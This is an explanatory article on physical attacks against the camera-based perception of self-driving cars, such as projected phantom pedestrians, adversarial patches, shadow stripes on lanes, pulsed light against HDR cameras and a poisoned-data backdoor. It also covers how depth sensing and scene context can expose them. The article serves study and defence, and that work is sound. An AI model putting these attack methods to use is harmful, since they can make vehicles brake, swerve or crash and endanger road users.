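# Physical attacks on the vision of self-driving cars, and how depth and context help to detect them

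## How a camera-based driving system finds objects and judges distance

A physical attack on a self-driving car's vision changes the scene around the car, or the light that reaches its sensors, so that the car's software misreads the road. The change can be a figure projected onto asphalt, a poster, a repeating pattern on a wall or a few stickers on a stop sign. The attacker does not have to break into the car's computers. The camera works normally and accurately records the scene, but the software reports a pedestrian where there is only light, or open road where there is a wall.

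*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) collects 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles. Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into objects, positions and distances. Many fake objects fit badly into the world around them, and a defender can use this to detect them. They may be flat, or at the wrong distance for their apparent size, which measuring depth can reveal. They may also appear where no such object belongs, which a defender can detect from scene context, meaning what surrounds an object in place and time. Whether a car can use either clue depends on how it finds objects and judges distance.

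### From one frame to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a person is standing in its lane, 20 metres ahead. The forward camera produces a frame, a grid of pixels that each hold a colour value but no distance. In the classical design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, the frame passes through separate stages for perception, prediction, planning and control.

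Perception starts with an object detector, a trained model that marks and labels objects in an image. Khan and colleagues write its output as a list of triples, each with a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. For this frame, one triple might be a box 85 pixels tall, the label "pedestrian" and a score of 0.94. The system discards boxes that score below a threshold.

A box in a single frame is weak evidence of an object, because a detector's boxes can appear and disappear from one frame to the next. A tracker compares the boxes in successive frames, links those that plausibly belong to the same object, and keeps a running estimate of the object's position and speed. A designer can make the system wait until a track has lasted several frames before it acts. Waiting reduces false alarms but delays the response, and this car travels a metre in three frames at 30 frames per second.

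The prediction stage forecasts where the person will be over the next few seconds. At 10 metres per second, the car will cover the 20 metres in two seconds. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs a little over 8 metres to stop, so it must start braking within about a second. If the person does not move, the planner sets a deceleration and the control stage converts it into brake pressure.

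Each stage relies on the one before it being right, as Khan and colleagues point out, so a perception error can affect braking. The car can stop suddenly for a pedestrian who isn't there, or fail to stop for an object it has missed. Objects are missed even without an attacker. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* recounts two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white trailers crossing the highway. Federal investigators found that the vision systems had failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

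Newer systems separate these stages less clearly. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera input to steering and braking with a single neural network, a design called end-to-end. The stages are still a useful guide, because many end-to-end systems keep some of the same structure internally. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list object queries (internal slots that each stand for one object) and occupancy fields (maps of which parts of space are filled) among the representations that influential designs retain. An end-to-end network still has to identify what is ahead and estimate how far away it is. It may be harder to check, though, because some defences inspect the box around each detected object, and the network may not output boxes.

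### Who is driving

The harm a mistaken box can do depends partly on whether a human can overrule it. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, defines six levels. At Level 0 the system gives only momentary help, such as a warning or an emergency intervention. At Level 1 it steers or controls speed continuously, and at Level 2 it does both. At these three levels the human drives and monitors, and the software is a driver-assistance system. At Level 3 the system drives but can prompt the human to take over. At Level 4 it needs no human driver within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

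NHTSA tells car buyers that every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention. This includes Tesla's supervised product, even though it does much of the driving. Driverless cars do operate as taxis. In December 2026, Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reported that Waymo's cars had driven over 200 million miles autonomously, compared with 10 million for Tesla's. Tesla did not make clear how many of its miles had a human supervisor.

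Automatic emergency braking is at the bottom of this scale, but it matters here because it stops the car when the perception system detects an obstacle. A false pedestrian can therefore make a car brake even if the car is far from self-driving. A US rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires the system, including braking for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles by September 2029. That deadline may slip. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes litigation and a regulatory freeze that have left carmakers unsure when the rule will take effect, and in what form.

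### What a detector learns from labelled images

To train a detector, people draw boxes around the objects in thousands of photographs and label each box. The model is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It predicts boxes and labels for a photograph, and a formula called the loss measures how far they differ from the human ones. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

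Training rewards the detector for matching the labels, so it learns to give a higher pedestrian score to image features that regularly appear with the label "pedestrian", such as the outline of a head and shoulders, the long edges of legs, and the contrast between clothing and road. The loss has no term for whether the object was solid or alive. The trained detector therefore gives a high score to any image patch whose outlines, edges and colours resemble those of the labelled examples, including a good photograph of a person.

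Training could in principle correct this if the data held many pictures of people with an instruction to reject them, but ordinary datasets mostly don't work this way. For *CityPersons* (2017), a widely used collection of street scenes, annotators searched every image for fake humans (people on posters, statues, mannequins, reflections in windows) and marked them as "ignore regions". By convention, a detection inside an ignore region counts neither as a success nor as a false alarm. This is sensible for a benchmark, where it would be odd to penalize a detector for finding a faithful picture of a person, but it also means that a detector trained this way isn't penalized for treating a poster as a pedestrian. *NOH-NMS* (2020), a later paper on pedestrian detection, gives about 35,000 people and 13,000 ignore regions in 5,000 images. *WiderPerson* (2019), another pedestrian dataset, also has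 annotations for fake humans.

Some labels are even more misleading. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, found reflections on car bodies and figures on posters labeled as distant groups of people. Training on those boxes rewards a model for detecting a poster as a crowd.

*The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), a large general-purpose collection, is an exception. In it, 5.45% of the training boxes have the attribute "Depiction", which marks a picture or sculpture of an object. Developers could use this attribute to teach a model to distinguish depictions from real objects. However, these boxes also have ordinary class labels, and a developer who trains on the classes alone still teaches the model that a bust is a person.

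This evidence is about public datasets. Carmakers keep their training data private, and their systems may handle posters better. But in experiments, a Tesla braked for a projected image of a pedestrian, which suggests that at least one commercial system had the same weakness.

### Why one image cannot separate size from distance

A detector that cannot tell a picture of a person from a real one might still be harmless if the car could determine that the picture was tiny and close, or flat on the ground. For geometric reasons, a single frame does not contain that information.

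Treat the camera as a pinhole. Light from the top and bottom of an object of height H, at distance Z, passes through the hole and lands on a sensor at distance f behind it, where it forms an image of height h. The triangle in front of the hole and the triangle behind it have the same angles, so h/f = H/Z, and therefore

h = fH/Z.

When the focal length f is in pixels, so is the image height h. If f is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres has an image height of 1,000 × 1.7 / 20 = 85 pixels. A 17-centimetre picture of that person at 2 metres has the same image height, 1,000 × 0.17 / 2 = 85 pixels, and so does a 3.4-metre figure on a billboard 40 metres away. Multiplying size and distance by the same factor leaves the image unchanged, so the frame determines only their ratio, H/Z.

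Software that assumes every pedestrian is about 1.7 metres tall will place all three at 20 metres. A sharper camera would not correct this, because it only measures the same ratio more precisely, but it may provide useful context by revealing the paper's edge or the billboard's frame.

### Five ways to recover distance

**Learned cues** are the cheapest way to judge distance. In monocular depth estimation, a trained model predicts distance from a single camera image, using regularities such as the usual size of a car or the point where an object meets the road. The method does not measure distance directly. It relies on the scene being arranged like those in the training data, and an attacker can alter the scene so that it isn't.

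**Motion** does add a measurement. As a car drives straight ahead, the image appears to flow outwards from one fixed point, the centre of expansion, which marks the direction of travel. Consider a stationary point that lies a distance X to the side of the car's path and Z ahead. It appears x = fX/Z pixels from the centre. The car moves forward at speed V, so Z shrinks by V metres every second. Differentiating gives an outward speed of fXV/Z², and since fX/Z is just x, this is

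outward speed = xV/Z pixels per second.

As a car drives forward, nearby objects move outward across the camera image quickly and distant ones move slowly. The software measures this movement between frames, called optical flow, and combines it with the car's speed, measured at the wheels, to calculate how far away the objects are.

Two limits of the formula matter for safety. At the centre of expansion x is zero, so a point dead ahead does not move in the image, and the software has to rely on the object's edges moving apart. The formula also assumes that the object is standing still. If the object moves along the road, V becomes the closing speed, and the flow gives only the ratio Z/V, the time to contact. A picture on the back of a van 2 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 1 metre per second, produces the same flow as a person standing 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres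 per second.

Motion also takes time to measure. Miller describes the cars that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted with cameras in 1994. They drove on motorways at up to 130 km/h and judged distance by comparing frames. This worked when they were slowly overtaking another vehicle, but when a car cut in sharply, the system needed several frames to work out where it was. At 130 km/h, a car travels 3.6 metres in a tenth of a second.

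**Stereo** removes the wait by taking two images at once, from cameras mounted side by side a distance B apart. A point at sideways position X from the left camera is at X − B from the right one. It therefore appears at fX/Z in the left image and f(X − B)/Z in the right. Subtract the two and X drops out. What remains is the disparity, d = fB/Z, and turning it round gives

Z = fB/d.

This method assumes that the software can find the same physical point in both images, but nothing about the object's size or movement. Matching points is hard on a blank wall or a repeating pattern. Accuracy also falls with distance. With f = 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, a one-pixel error in d shifts the estimate by about 1.3 metres at a range of 20 metres, and by about 12 metres at 60 metres.

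**Lidar** measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The pulse travels out and back, so the distance Z is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light. Khan and colleagues say lidar gives precise depth and a view all the way round the car, as a cloud of three-dimensional points. The distance calculation assumes that the light received is the lidar's own pulse, reflected from the surface it was aimed at.

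**Radar** works similarly but uses radio waves, and it also measures an object's closing speed directly from the frequency shift of the echo. It works well in fog and rain, but its angular resolution is coarser than a camera's or lidar's, so it shows an object's shape poorly. To be detected, an object must reflect radio waves well enough to stand out from its surroundings.

The table gives the readings for the person and the small picture, which are both stationary. The car moves at 10 metres per second, the tracked point is 40 pixels from the centre of expansion, and the stereo cameras are 30 centimetres apart.

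| Source of distance | Quantity measured | Person, 1.7 m tall at 20 m | Picture, 17 cm tall at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Height in the image | 85 pixels | 85 pixels |
| Motion | Outward speed | 20 pixels per second | 200 pixels per second |
| Stereo | Disparity | 15 pixels | 150 pixels |
| Lidar | Delay of the pulse | 133 nanoseconds | 13 nanoseconds |

In every row but the first, the two differ by a factor of ten. This is the basic argument for using depth as a defence. However, all these methods measure the distance to a surface without identifying what the surface is. A life-size cardboard figure at 20 metres gives the same distance as a person at 20 metres. To reject it, a system would have to detect that the figure is flat or out of place.

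Carmakers disagree about how much of this equipment a car needs. Waymo fits cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, so they must judge distance from learned cues, motion and any overlap between their cameras' views. Miller reports Tesla's argument that people drive with their eyes and a brain, so cameras and enough computing should be sufficient. Tesla's approach was also cheaper, at perhaps $2,000 in 2019, when a Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers. Miller replies that cameras are passive and depend on ambient light, so glare or darkness can impair them, while lidar and radar supply their own signal. Deliberate deception is a second reason to want an active sensor, because a measurement that does not come from an image is harder to fake with one. How much the sensor helps depends on what the software does when the sensors' readings conflict.

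### Adversarial examples

A poster of a pedestrian fools a detector because it shows features that the detector correctly learned to associate with pedestrians. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often with a change that a person would overlook or dismiss as decoration.

The method adapts a calculation used in training. During training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and adjusts the pixels. After many small adjustments, the image still looks like a turtle to a person, but the model labels it a rifle.

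Early examples of this kind were fragile. An image tuned pixel by pixel can lose its effect when it is printed and photographed from the side. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, notes this weakness in perturbations from digital-only algorithms and lists changing distance and viewing angle among the conditions that an attack has to withstand. For a while this fragility seemed to offer protection, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that some researchers had concluded that physical attacks were not feasible and posed no threat.

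Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that they could be made robust. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for one pattern that works on average over all the ways a camera might view it. Let x be the original appearance of the object, x′ the altered one, and y the wrong label that the attacker wants. Let t be one possible viewing condition, such as a particular angle, distance and brightness, drawn from a range of conditions T. The attacker chooses x′ to maximise

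the average, over t drawn from T, of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

The first term is high when the model gives the wrong label y to the altered object under condition t. The second term penalises visible differences from the original under the same condition, where d measures the difference and λ sets the weight of the penalty. There are too many conditions to try them all, so at each step the computer draws a new random batch, calculates which change to the pattern would help most across the batch, and makes a small change in that direction. For printed objects, the range T also included camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

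The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, an image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. The attack worked less well on a printed baseball, which was labelled as the chosen target, espresso, in 59 photographs. The classifier had labelled the unaltered prints correctly every time. These early results showed that a physical pattern can still fool a classifier when the viewpoint changes. They are not direct evidence about a moving car, because the classifier only names the main object in a picture. However, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that others had already extended the method to Faster R-CNN, a detector that draws boxes. An attack on a detector replaces the first term of the formula. To hide a real object, for instance, the attacker minimises the detector's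 score for it.

Athalye and colleagues found that an alteration generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions. A pattern meant to work from 40 metres down to 5, in sun and shade, will therefore tend to be visible to a passer-by, even if nobody would guess its purpose.

The turtle was a white-box attack: the researchers had full access to the model, including the calculations that show how each pixel affects the output. Carmakers do not publish their models, so someone attacking a car on sale usually has to mount a black-box attack, without knowing the model's internals. The attacker can build the pattern on a public model and hope that it also works on the car's. An attack that works on a model other than the one it was built on is said to transfer. How often attacks transfer varies a great deal, so a high success rate on a research detector is weak evidence about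 any particular car. A projected or on-screen picture of a person needs no optimisation and no access to the model, because almost any detector trained to find people has learned the features that the picture contains.

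## How attacks on driving perception are classified

A defender needs different evidence to detect a projected pedestrian than to detect a sticker on a stop sign, so it helps to classify the attacks before examining each one. For one such classification, Khan and colleagues selected 48 papers published between 2019 and 2025 from 124 candidates and coded each along seven dimensions. They also identified 20 attack methods, which differ in the medium the attacker uses, the part of the perception system that goes wrong, or the physical principle involved.

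### Seven dimensions, three media, five goals

One of the 48 studies can illustrate all seven dimensions. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed a printed patch that looks like a stained road repair and makes a lane-centring system steer out of its lane. Khan and colleagues code such a study by:

1. The sensor under attack: camera, lidar, radar or a combination. The road patch targets the camera.
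2. The stage at which the attack interferes: the sensor's input, the processing, or the fusion of several sensors. The patch changes the input.
3. The consequence: a wrong label, an object that the system misses, invents or loses track of, or a wrong lane. Here it is a wrong lane.
4. The attacker's knowledge: white-box, black-box, or grey-box, which means partial knowledge such as the model's architecture without its weights. Khan and colleagues list the patch as black-box. This looks like a mistake, because Sato and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system.
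5. The attack surface: the physical world, as here, or the sensor itself, as when someone fires a laser into a lidar.
6. The test environment: simulation, recorded data or the real world. Sato and colleagues used recorded drives, a simulator and a real car.
7. Whether the researchers propose sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors) as a defence. Sato and colleagues discuss it.

The three attack media are patches, 3D objects and signal spoofers. Patches include stickers, graffiti and printed textures. The 3D objects include traffic cones, cardboard, cargo on a car's roof and foil-wrapped shapes that disturb radar. Signal spoofers send laser light, radio waves, sound or electromagnetic interference into a sensor. Khan and colleagues also classify an image projected onto a sign as a signal, which is an awkward fit because a camera records it as a picture, much like a poster. Their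 collection leaves out the experiments in which a Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian.

Attacks on driving perception can be classified by five goals, two of which are hiding and appearing. A hiding attack prevents the system from detecting a real object. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a sheet of A4 paper on the chest. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but did not find the person when the sheet carried the adversarial pattern. An appearing attack makes the system detect something that is not there. For example, a patch from *PhysPatch* (2025) led the model GPT-4o to report a nonexistent stop sign.

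In a target attack, the attacker wants the system to produce one particular wrong label, while in a non-target attack any wrong label is enough. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80. This would be a target attack if the attacker specifically wanted 80, and a non-target attack otherwise. A move-in, move-out attack shifts the tracker's box away from the object, so that a parked car might seem to enter the lane.

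### Where the research is thin

Of the 48 studies, 41 involve attacks on the sensor's input, 7 on processing and 6 on fusion, with some studies counted at more than one stage. The high count for input is unsurprising, since changing the scene in front of a car always changes its input. This is a count of published papers, so it is weak evidence of which attacks are most dangerous or most likely.

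Only seven papers study attacks on fused perception, and several of those test attacks that corrupt a single sensor. This small number is more worrying because 16 of the 48 papers recommend fusion as a defence. Khan and colleagues found no evidence in those 16 that fusion would stop the attack in question. They also simulated an attack on camera and lidar together, and it made a fusion model detect a pedestrian that was not there.

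Only 15 papers include real-world tests, and fewer cover varied weather. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to cost, since such tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars. The available simulators are a poor substitute because they were built for developing cars and do not model effects such as a laser overloading a camera sensor.

### Two surveys that sort differently

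*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) covers 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, and sorts the attacks into 34 types. It focuses mainly on how errors spread. For each type, it gives a graph that runs from the attack, through errors in the car's software, to a physical result, with conditions attached to the links. For example, a patch can hide an obstacle from the camera. If no other sensor detects the obstacle, the planner gets no data about it, and the car may hit it if it is close and in the car's path.

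Two experts built each graph by hand and then reconciled their versions. In a pilot study, 15 researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. On each measure of correctness, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how they represented uncertainty. The graphs therefore seem to show fairly accurately what can lead to what, but not how often it would. They also assume separate modules for perception, planning and control, and Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving networks.

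Their count on fusion is consistent with Khan and colleagues'. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localization (working out where the car is), researchers had tested only 4 against fused sensors.

Gupta and Passerone classify attacks from the perspective of a security engineer protecting the whole system, from training data to the finished car. They place eight kinds of attack, including model theft and message interception, on three attack surfaces (data, model and input), and rate each kind by its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Nearly all physical attacks, whether they use a sticker, a fake pedestrian or a laser aimed at a lidar, fall into one category, "evasion", which is too coarse for choosing between depth and context as a defence. Their comparison of sensors is more useful here. An attacker needs line of sight and little skill to deceive a camera with a printed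 patch, but needs a calibrated laser to deceive lidar and radio equipment to deceive radar.

Classification schemes also cover attacks that start before the car is built. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), poisoned training data caused a lane-detection model to fail when traffic cones were in view. The trigger worked in 57 of 100 photographs taken on closed roads. Gupta and Passerone would call this an attack on data, while Khan and colleagues place data poisoning at the processing stage. The roadside cones are real, at their true distance and in a plausible place, so checking their depth and context would not reveal the attack.

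### Fake, hide, relabel or move

Khan and colleagues' scheme lists five attack goals, none of which is to produce a false distance estimate. They classify two patches that corrupt monocular depth estimation as hiding attacks, and a third attack on the same task as move-in, move-out. Zhang and colleagues list depth errors separately from false, missed and mislabelled objects. To judge what depth and context can contribute, it is most useful to ask which part of the car's representation of the scene an attack has made false.

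If the attack fakes an object, the system has a box to inspect, and both depth and context can help.

Hiding attacks are harder to detect because a defence that inspects bounding boxes has no box to inspect. But the obstacle still occupies space, so a sensor that measures distance without first recognizing objects can detect a surface in the way. Earlier frames may also help, since solid objects do not normally vanish.

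Depth is of little use when an attack changes an object's label. A speed-limit sign with a sticker on it is still a real sign at its real distance, so only context, such as a map or the type of road, can suggest that the car has misread the limit.

An attack on distance corrupts the quantity that a depth check relies on. The defender then needs a second measurement that does not have the same weakness, or context such as the object's apparent size.

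The table places the main attacks on this scale. Its last two columns give what one would expect from the geometry, not test results.

| Attack | Medium | What becomes false | Can depth expose it? | Can context expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected on a road or shown on a screen | Light | Fakes an object | Yes, the figure is flat | Yes, if the place is implausible |
| Projected traffic sign | Light | Fakes an object | Partly, as real signs are flat too | Yes, if no sign belongs there |
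| Wall painted as open road | Painted surface | Hides an obstacle | Yes, the wall is a near surface | Partly, at the wall's edges |
| Patch against single-image distance estimates | Patch | Changes distance | Only with a second method | Partly, from the object's size |
| Repeating pattern against stereo cameras | Patch | Changes distance | Only with a second method | Partly, from neighbouring surfaces |
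| False lidar or radar echoes | Signal | Fakes, hides or moves an object | Only with another sensor | Partly, from implausible motion |
| Object built to escape camera and lidar | 3D object | Hides an obstacle | Only with an unaffected sensor | Little |
| Altered traffic sign | Patch | Changes a label or hides the sign | No | Yes, with a map |
| Sign or patch aimed at a language-using model | Patch | Fakes an object or changes the decision | Rarely | Yes, if it does not suit the scene |
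| Altered road surface | Patch or light | Shifts a lane line | No, real lines are flat too | Yes, from earlier frames or a map |
| Pulsed light at the camera | Signal | Spoils the image | Yes, with lidar or radar | Yes, from sudden changes in brightness |

### Altered road surfaces

A lane-centring system finds the painted lines in the camera image, fits curves to them and steers towards the middle of the lane. Sato and colleagues describe an early attack by the Chinese company Tencent, in which white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines made Tesla's Autopilot follow a lane that did not exist. They wanted to know whether the same could happen on roads with proper markings, where such systems are meant to work.

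Fooling the camera for a single frame barely moves the car. In OpenPilot, the open-source driver-assistance system that Sato and colleagues attacked, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. At 72 km/h, one bad frame moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The attack therefore has to succeed in frame after frame, and each success turns the car slightly, which changes what the camera sees next. Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict the camera's view after each steering error, then optimized the pattern over the whole sequence to bend the detected lane.

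An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a commonly used figure for a driver's reaction time. That meant drifting 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. Across 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, in 0.903 seconds or less on average. At 72 km/h the car covers about 18 metres in that time, so even an attentive driver would probably react too late. The evidence from a real car is less direct because the researchers injected traces of the attack into the vehicle. The car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials with automatic emergency braking switched on.

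The later paper *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, updated in 2026) replaced the patch with stripes of sunlight inside a shadow. Lane detectors often try to remove shadows from the image first, but this step tends to preserve bright areas, which the detector can then mistake for lane markings. The stripes caused lane violations in up to 100% of simulated runs. In a physical test, a car fitted with a Comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device, left its lane and hit a barrier. In a simulated drive, 83.6% of participants did not notice the pattern.

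Measuring depth would not have helped, because paint, stickers and sunlight all lie on the road surface. Blurring or compressing the image gave only limited protection. Context over time helped more, as tracking the lane from frame to frame stopped the system from accepting 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lanes. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that shadow attacks in general depend heavily on the time of day and the weather, which limits this attack too. That paper describes roadside attacks on systems that build a map of the road as the car drives.

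### Light aimed at the camera

An attacker can also spoil the image itself. A crude way is to shine a strong, steady light into the lens until the sensor saturates. A subtler way is to use a fast-flickering light, which shows up as stripes in the image because many cameras read it row by row. Gupta and Passerone describe a version that people cannot see but that makes a classifier misread traffic signs.

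Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, described in *Lights, Camera, Attack*. To capture bright and dark areas together, many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them. Merging relies on the lighting staying the same throughout. Pulsed light reaches some exposures more than others, which can make the merged picture darker than it would have been with no added light. The attacker does not need to know the merging method or synchronize exactly with the camera. The attack does not target cameras that capture the whole range in a single shot.

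The effect varied widely across the eight cameras tested. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro went extremely dark, as did 33.7% from a home security camera. In a test with OpenPilot, the attack severely darkened the area around a traffic cone in 23.0% of frames, and the display stopped showing the planned path. The car was stationary, so the test does not show what would happen on the road. Simulations suggest that the attack works best in low light, at short range and with the source pointing almost straight at the camera.

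Domeke and colleagues' proposed defence compares exposures taken moments apart and discards any that disagrees with the others before the merge. It compares exposures because the attack fakes no object, so there is no box to check for flatness or an odd position. In a night-time test, it detected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median error in brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. However, they ran the test on their own merging software. A carmaker would probably need the camera's manufacturer to build in the defence, because the finished image no longer contains the separate exposures.

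## Projected and on-screen images that made a Tesla brake

Light can also add an object to an otherwise normal picture. A team led by Ben Nassi at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected a human figure onto a road, and a Tesla Model X braked for it. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, describe this and several related tests. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.)

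Nassi and colleagues define a phantom as a visual object without depth that deceives a driver-assistance system into treating it as real. A projector or a digital screen can produce one from an ordinary picture of a person, a car or a traffic sign. A split-second phantom appears so briefly that a driver is unlikely to notice it. They write of "a few milliseconds", which is an exaggeration, since reliable detection in their tests took about a tenth of a second with one system and four-tenths with the other.

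A phantom is a recognisable picture, so the attacker needs no access to the model. The attacker only has to know how long to show the picture, as Moiseev (2021) points out in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, a summary of the team's conference talk.

A phantom also leaves no object behind, unlike a sticker, which stays on the road until somebody removes it. A projection vanishes when the light goes off. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues write on the project's web page that the attack leaves no evidence at the scene, but this is probably too strong. A phantom has to appear in the car's camera images to work, so a car that saves its footage would have a record of it.

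### The projected pedestrian

With permission from the local authorities, the team closed a road, projected a figure onto the asphalt and drove a Model X towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 mph (23 km/h) but did not stop. The test shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would.

The figure differed from a real person in ways a camera could in principle have measured. Nassi explained in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* that the team distorted the picture so that it would look upright to the car's camera. A distortion like this is correct for only one camera position, so it could not stay correct as the car moved.

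Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A point on the road Z metres ahead then appears 1,000 × 1.4 / Z pixels below the horizon. If a picture of a person lies on the road from 20 to 40 metres ahead, its feet are 70 pixels below the horizon and its head is 35 pixels below, so it is 35 pixels tall. An upright figure 0.7 metres high, standing 20 metres away, would look the same. After the car drives 10 metres, the picture stretches from 10 to 30 metres ahead and is 93 pixels tall, but the upright figure would be only 70 pixels tall. At 18 mph, this difference takes about 1.2 seconds to appear.

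The horizon is another clue. Every point on a flat road appears below it, while the head of a 1.7-metre adult appears above it, because the head is higher than the camera. A picture on the road can therefore only imitate someone whose head is lower than the camera. A car can't reject a figure just because it is entirely below the horizon, since it may be a child. The Model X braked anyway, so either its software did not use such clues or they did not outweigh the resemblance to a person.

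In an earlier version of the paper, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) also reported that projected lane lines could make the car steer into the oncoming lane.

### A stop sign in an advertisement

For the on-screen test, the team put a television in the middle of a closed campus road as a substitute for a digital billboard. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) report inserting a stop sign into a corner of a McDonald's advertisement for 500 milliseconds. The Model X, driving on Autopilot (Tesla's driver-assistance system), stopped in the middle of the road. The project's web page gives the duration as 125 milliseconds, apparently confusing it with the figure for another device.

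The team had first measured how long a sign had to be visible. They projected 24 videos, each at 24 frames per second, onto a screen two metres in front of the car. In each second of a video, a stop sign appeared once, for k consecutive frames, with k differing between videos. Because a real phantom might start at any moment, the sign appeared one frame later in each successive second, until it reached the end of the second. Each video therefore showed the sign 25 − k times, once for each possible starting position.

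The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames, but the longest durations had the fewest trials. The table assumes the team played each video once. Its last column gives the detection rate at which the car would still get a perfect score by luck one time in twenty.

| Frames | Duration | Presentations | Detection rate that a perfect score cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
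| 11 | 458 ms | 14 | 81% |
| 12 | 500 ms | 13 | 79% |
| 18 | 750 ms | 7 | 65% |
| 24 | 1,000 ms | 1 | 5% |

Pooling these durations is reasonable because a longer sign should not be harder to detect. The videos with 11 or more frames contain 105 presentations, and detecting all of them would suggest a true rate above 97%. However, the presentations were not independent. They all involved the same car and screen, and the blank gap between two signs was only 25 − k frames. For a sign lasting 20 frames, the gap was five frames, or about a fifth of a second. A tracker that retains an object through short gaps might have counted several presentations as one long sign.

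The experiment supports a threshold of roughly 0.4 seconds under these conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that a phantom shown for longer will be detected. Raising the threshold would force an attacker to show the phantom for longer, but would also delay the car's response to real hazards. Moiseev calculates that a car travelling at 60 km/h covers almost 7 metres in 0.4 seconds.

### Why a picture passes for an object

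According to Nassi and colleagues, phantoms fool object detectors because the detectors essentially match features, and a phantom has the same geometry, edges, outline and colours as the real object. They add that the training data contained no projections labelled as fake, so the detectors had not learned to reject them. In a statement from Ben-Gurion University (2020), Nassi called this a fundamental flaw in object detectors, not a bug.

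The best evidence for the first part comes from the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera with a small display that only informs and warns the driver (Level 0). In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues drove towards a projected speed-limit sign, changing one property of the sign at a time. The device accepted the sign in every colour scheme they tried, even black and white, but ignored it in all seven altered shapes, which included a triangle, a hexagon and a star. A flash of 100 milliseconds was enough, but shorter ones failed. The attack could succeed at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night.

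They also projected 21 unusual speed limits. The device ignored 15 of them and read 5 km/h correctly. It converted the other five to more common limits, reading 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. This is consistent with a model that picks the closest match from a fixed list and discards poor matches, without checking whether a limit such as 71 makes sense. In a more realistic test, a drone projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside a street with a limit of 30, and the device displayed 90.

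In a follow-up, *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) projected signs onto the leaves of a tree and also used a printed lottery advertisement whose winning numbers resembled speed-limit signs. The Mobileye device accepted both, and the researchers concluded that the device ignores context. The advertisement supports this fairly well. The tree is weaker evidence, because a sign could plausibly stand where a roadside tree stands, and the odd thing about the projected sign was its surface. A few acceptances show that context did not prevent an error in these scenes, but not that the software gives context no weight.

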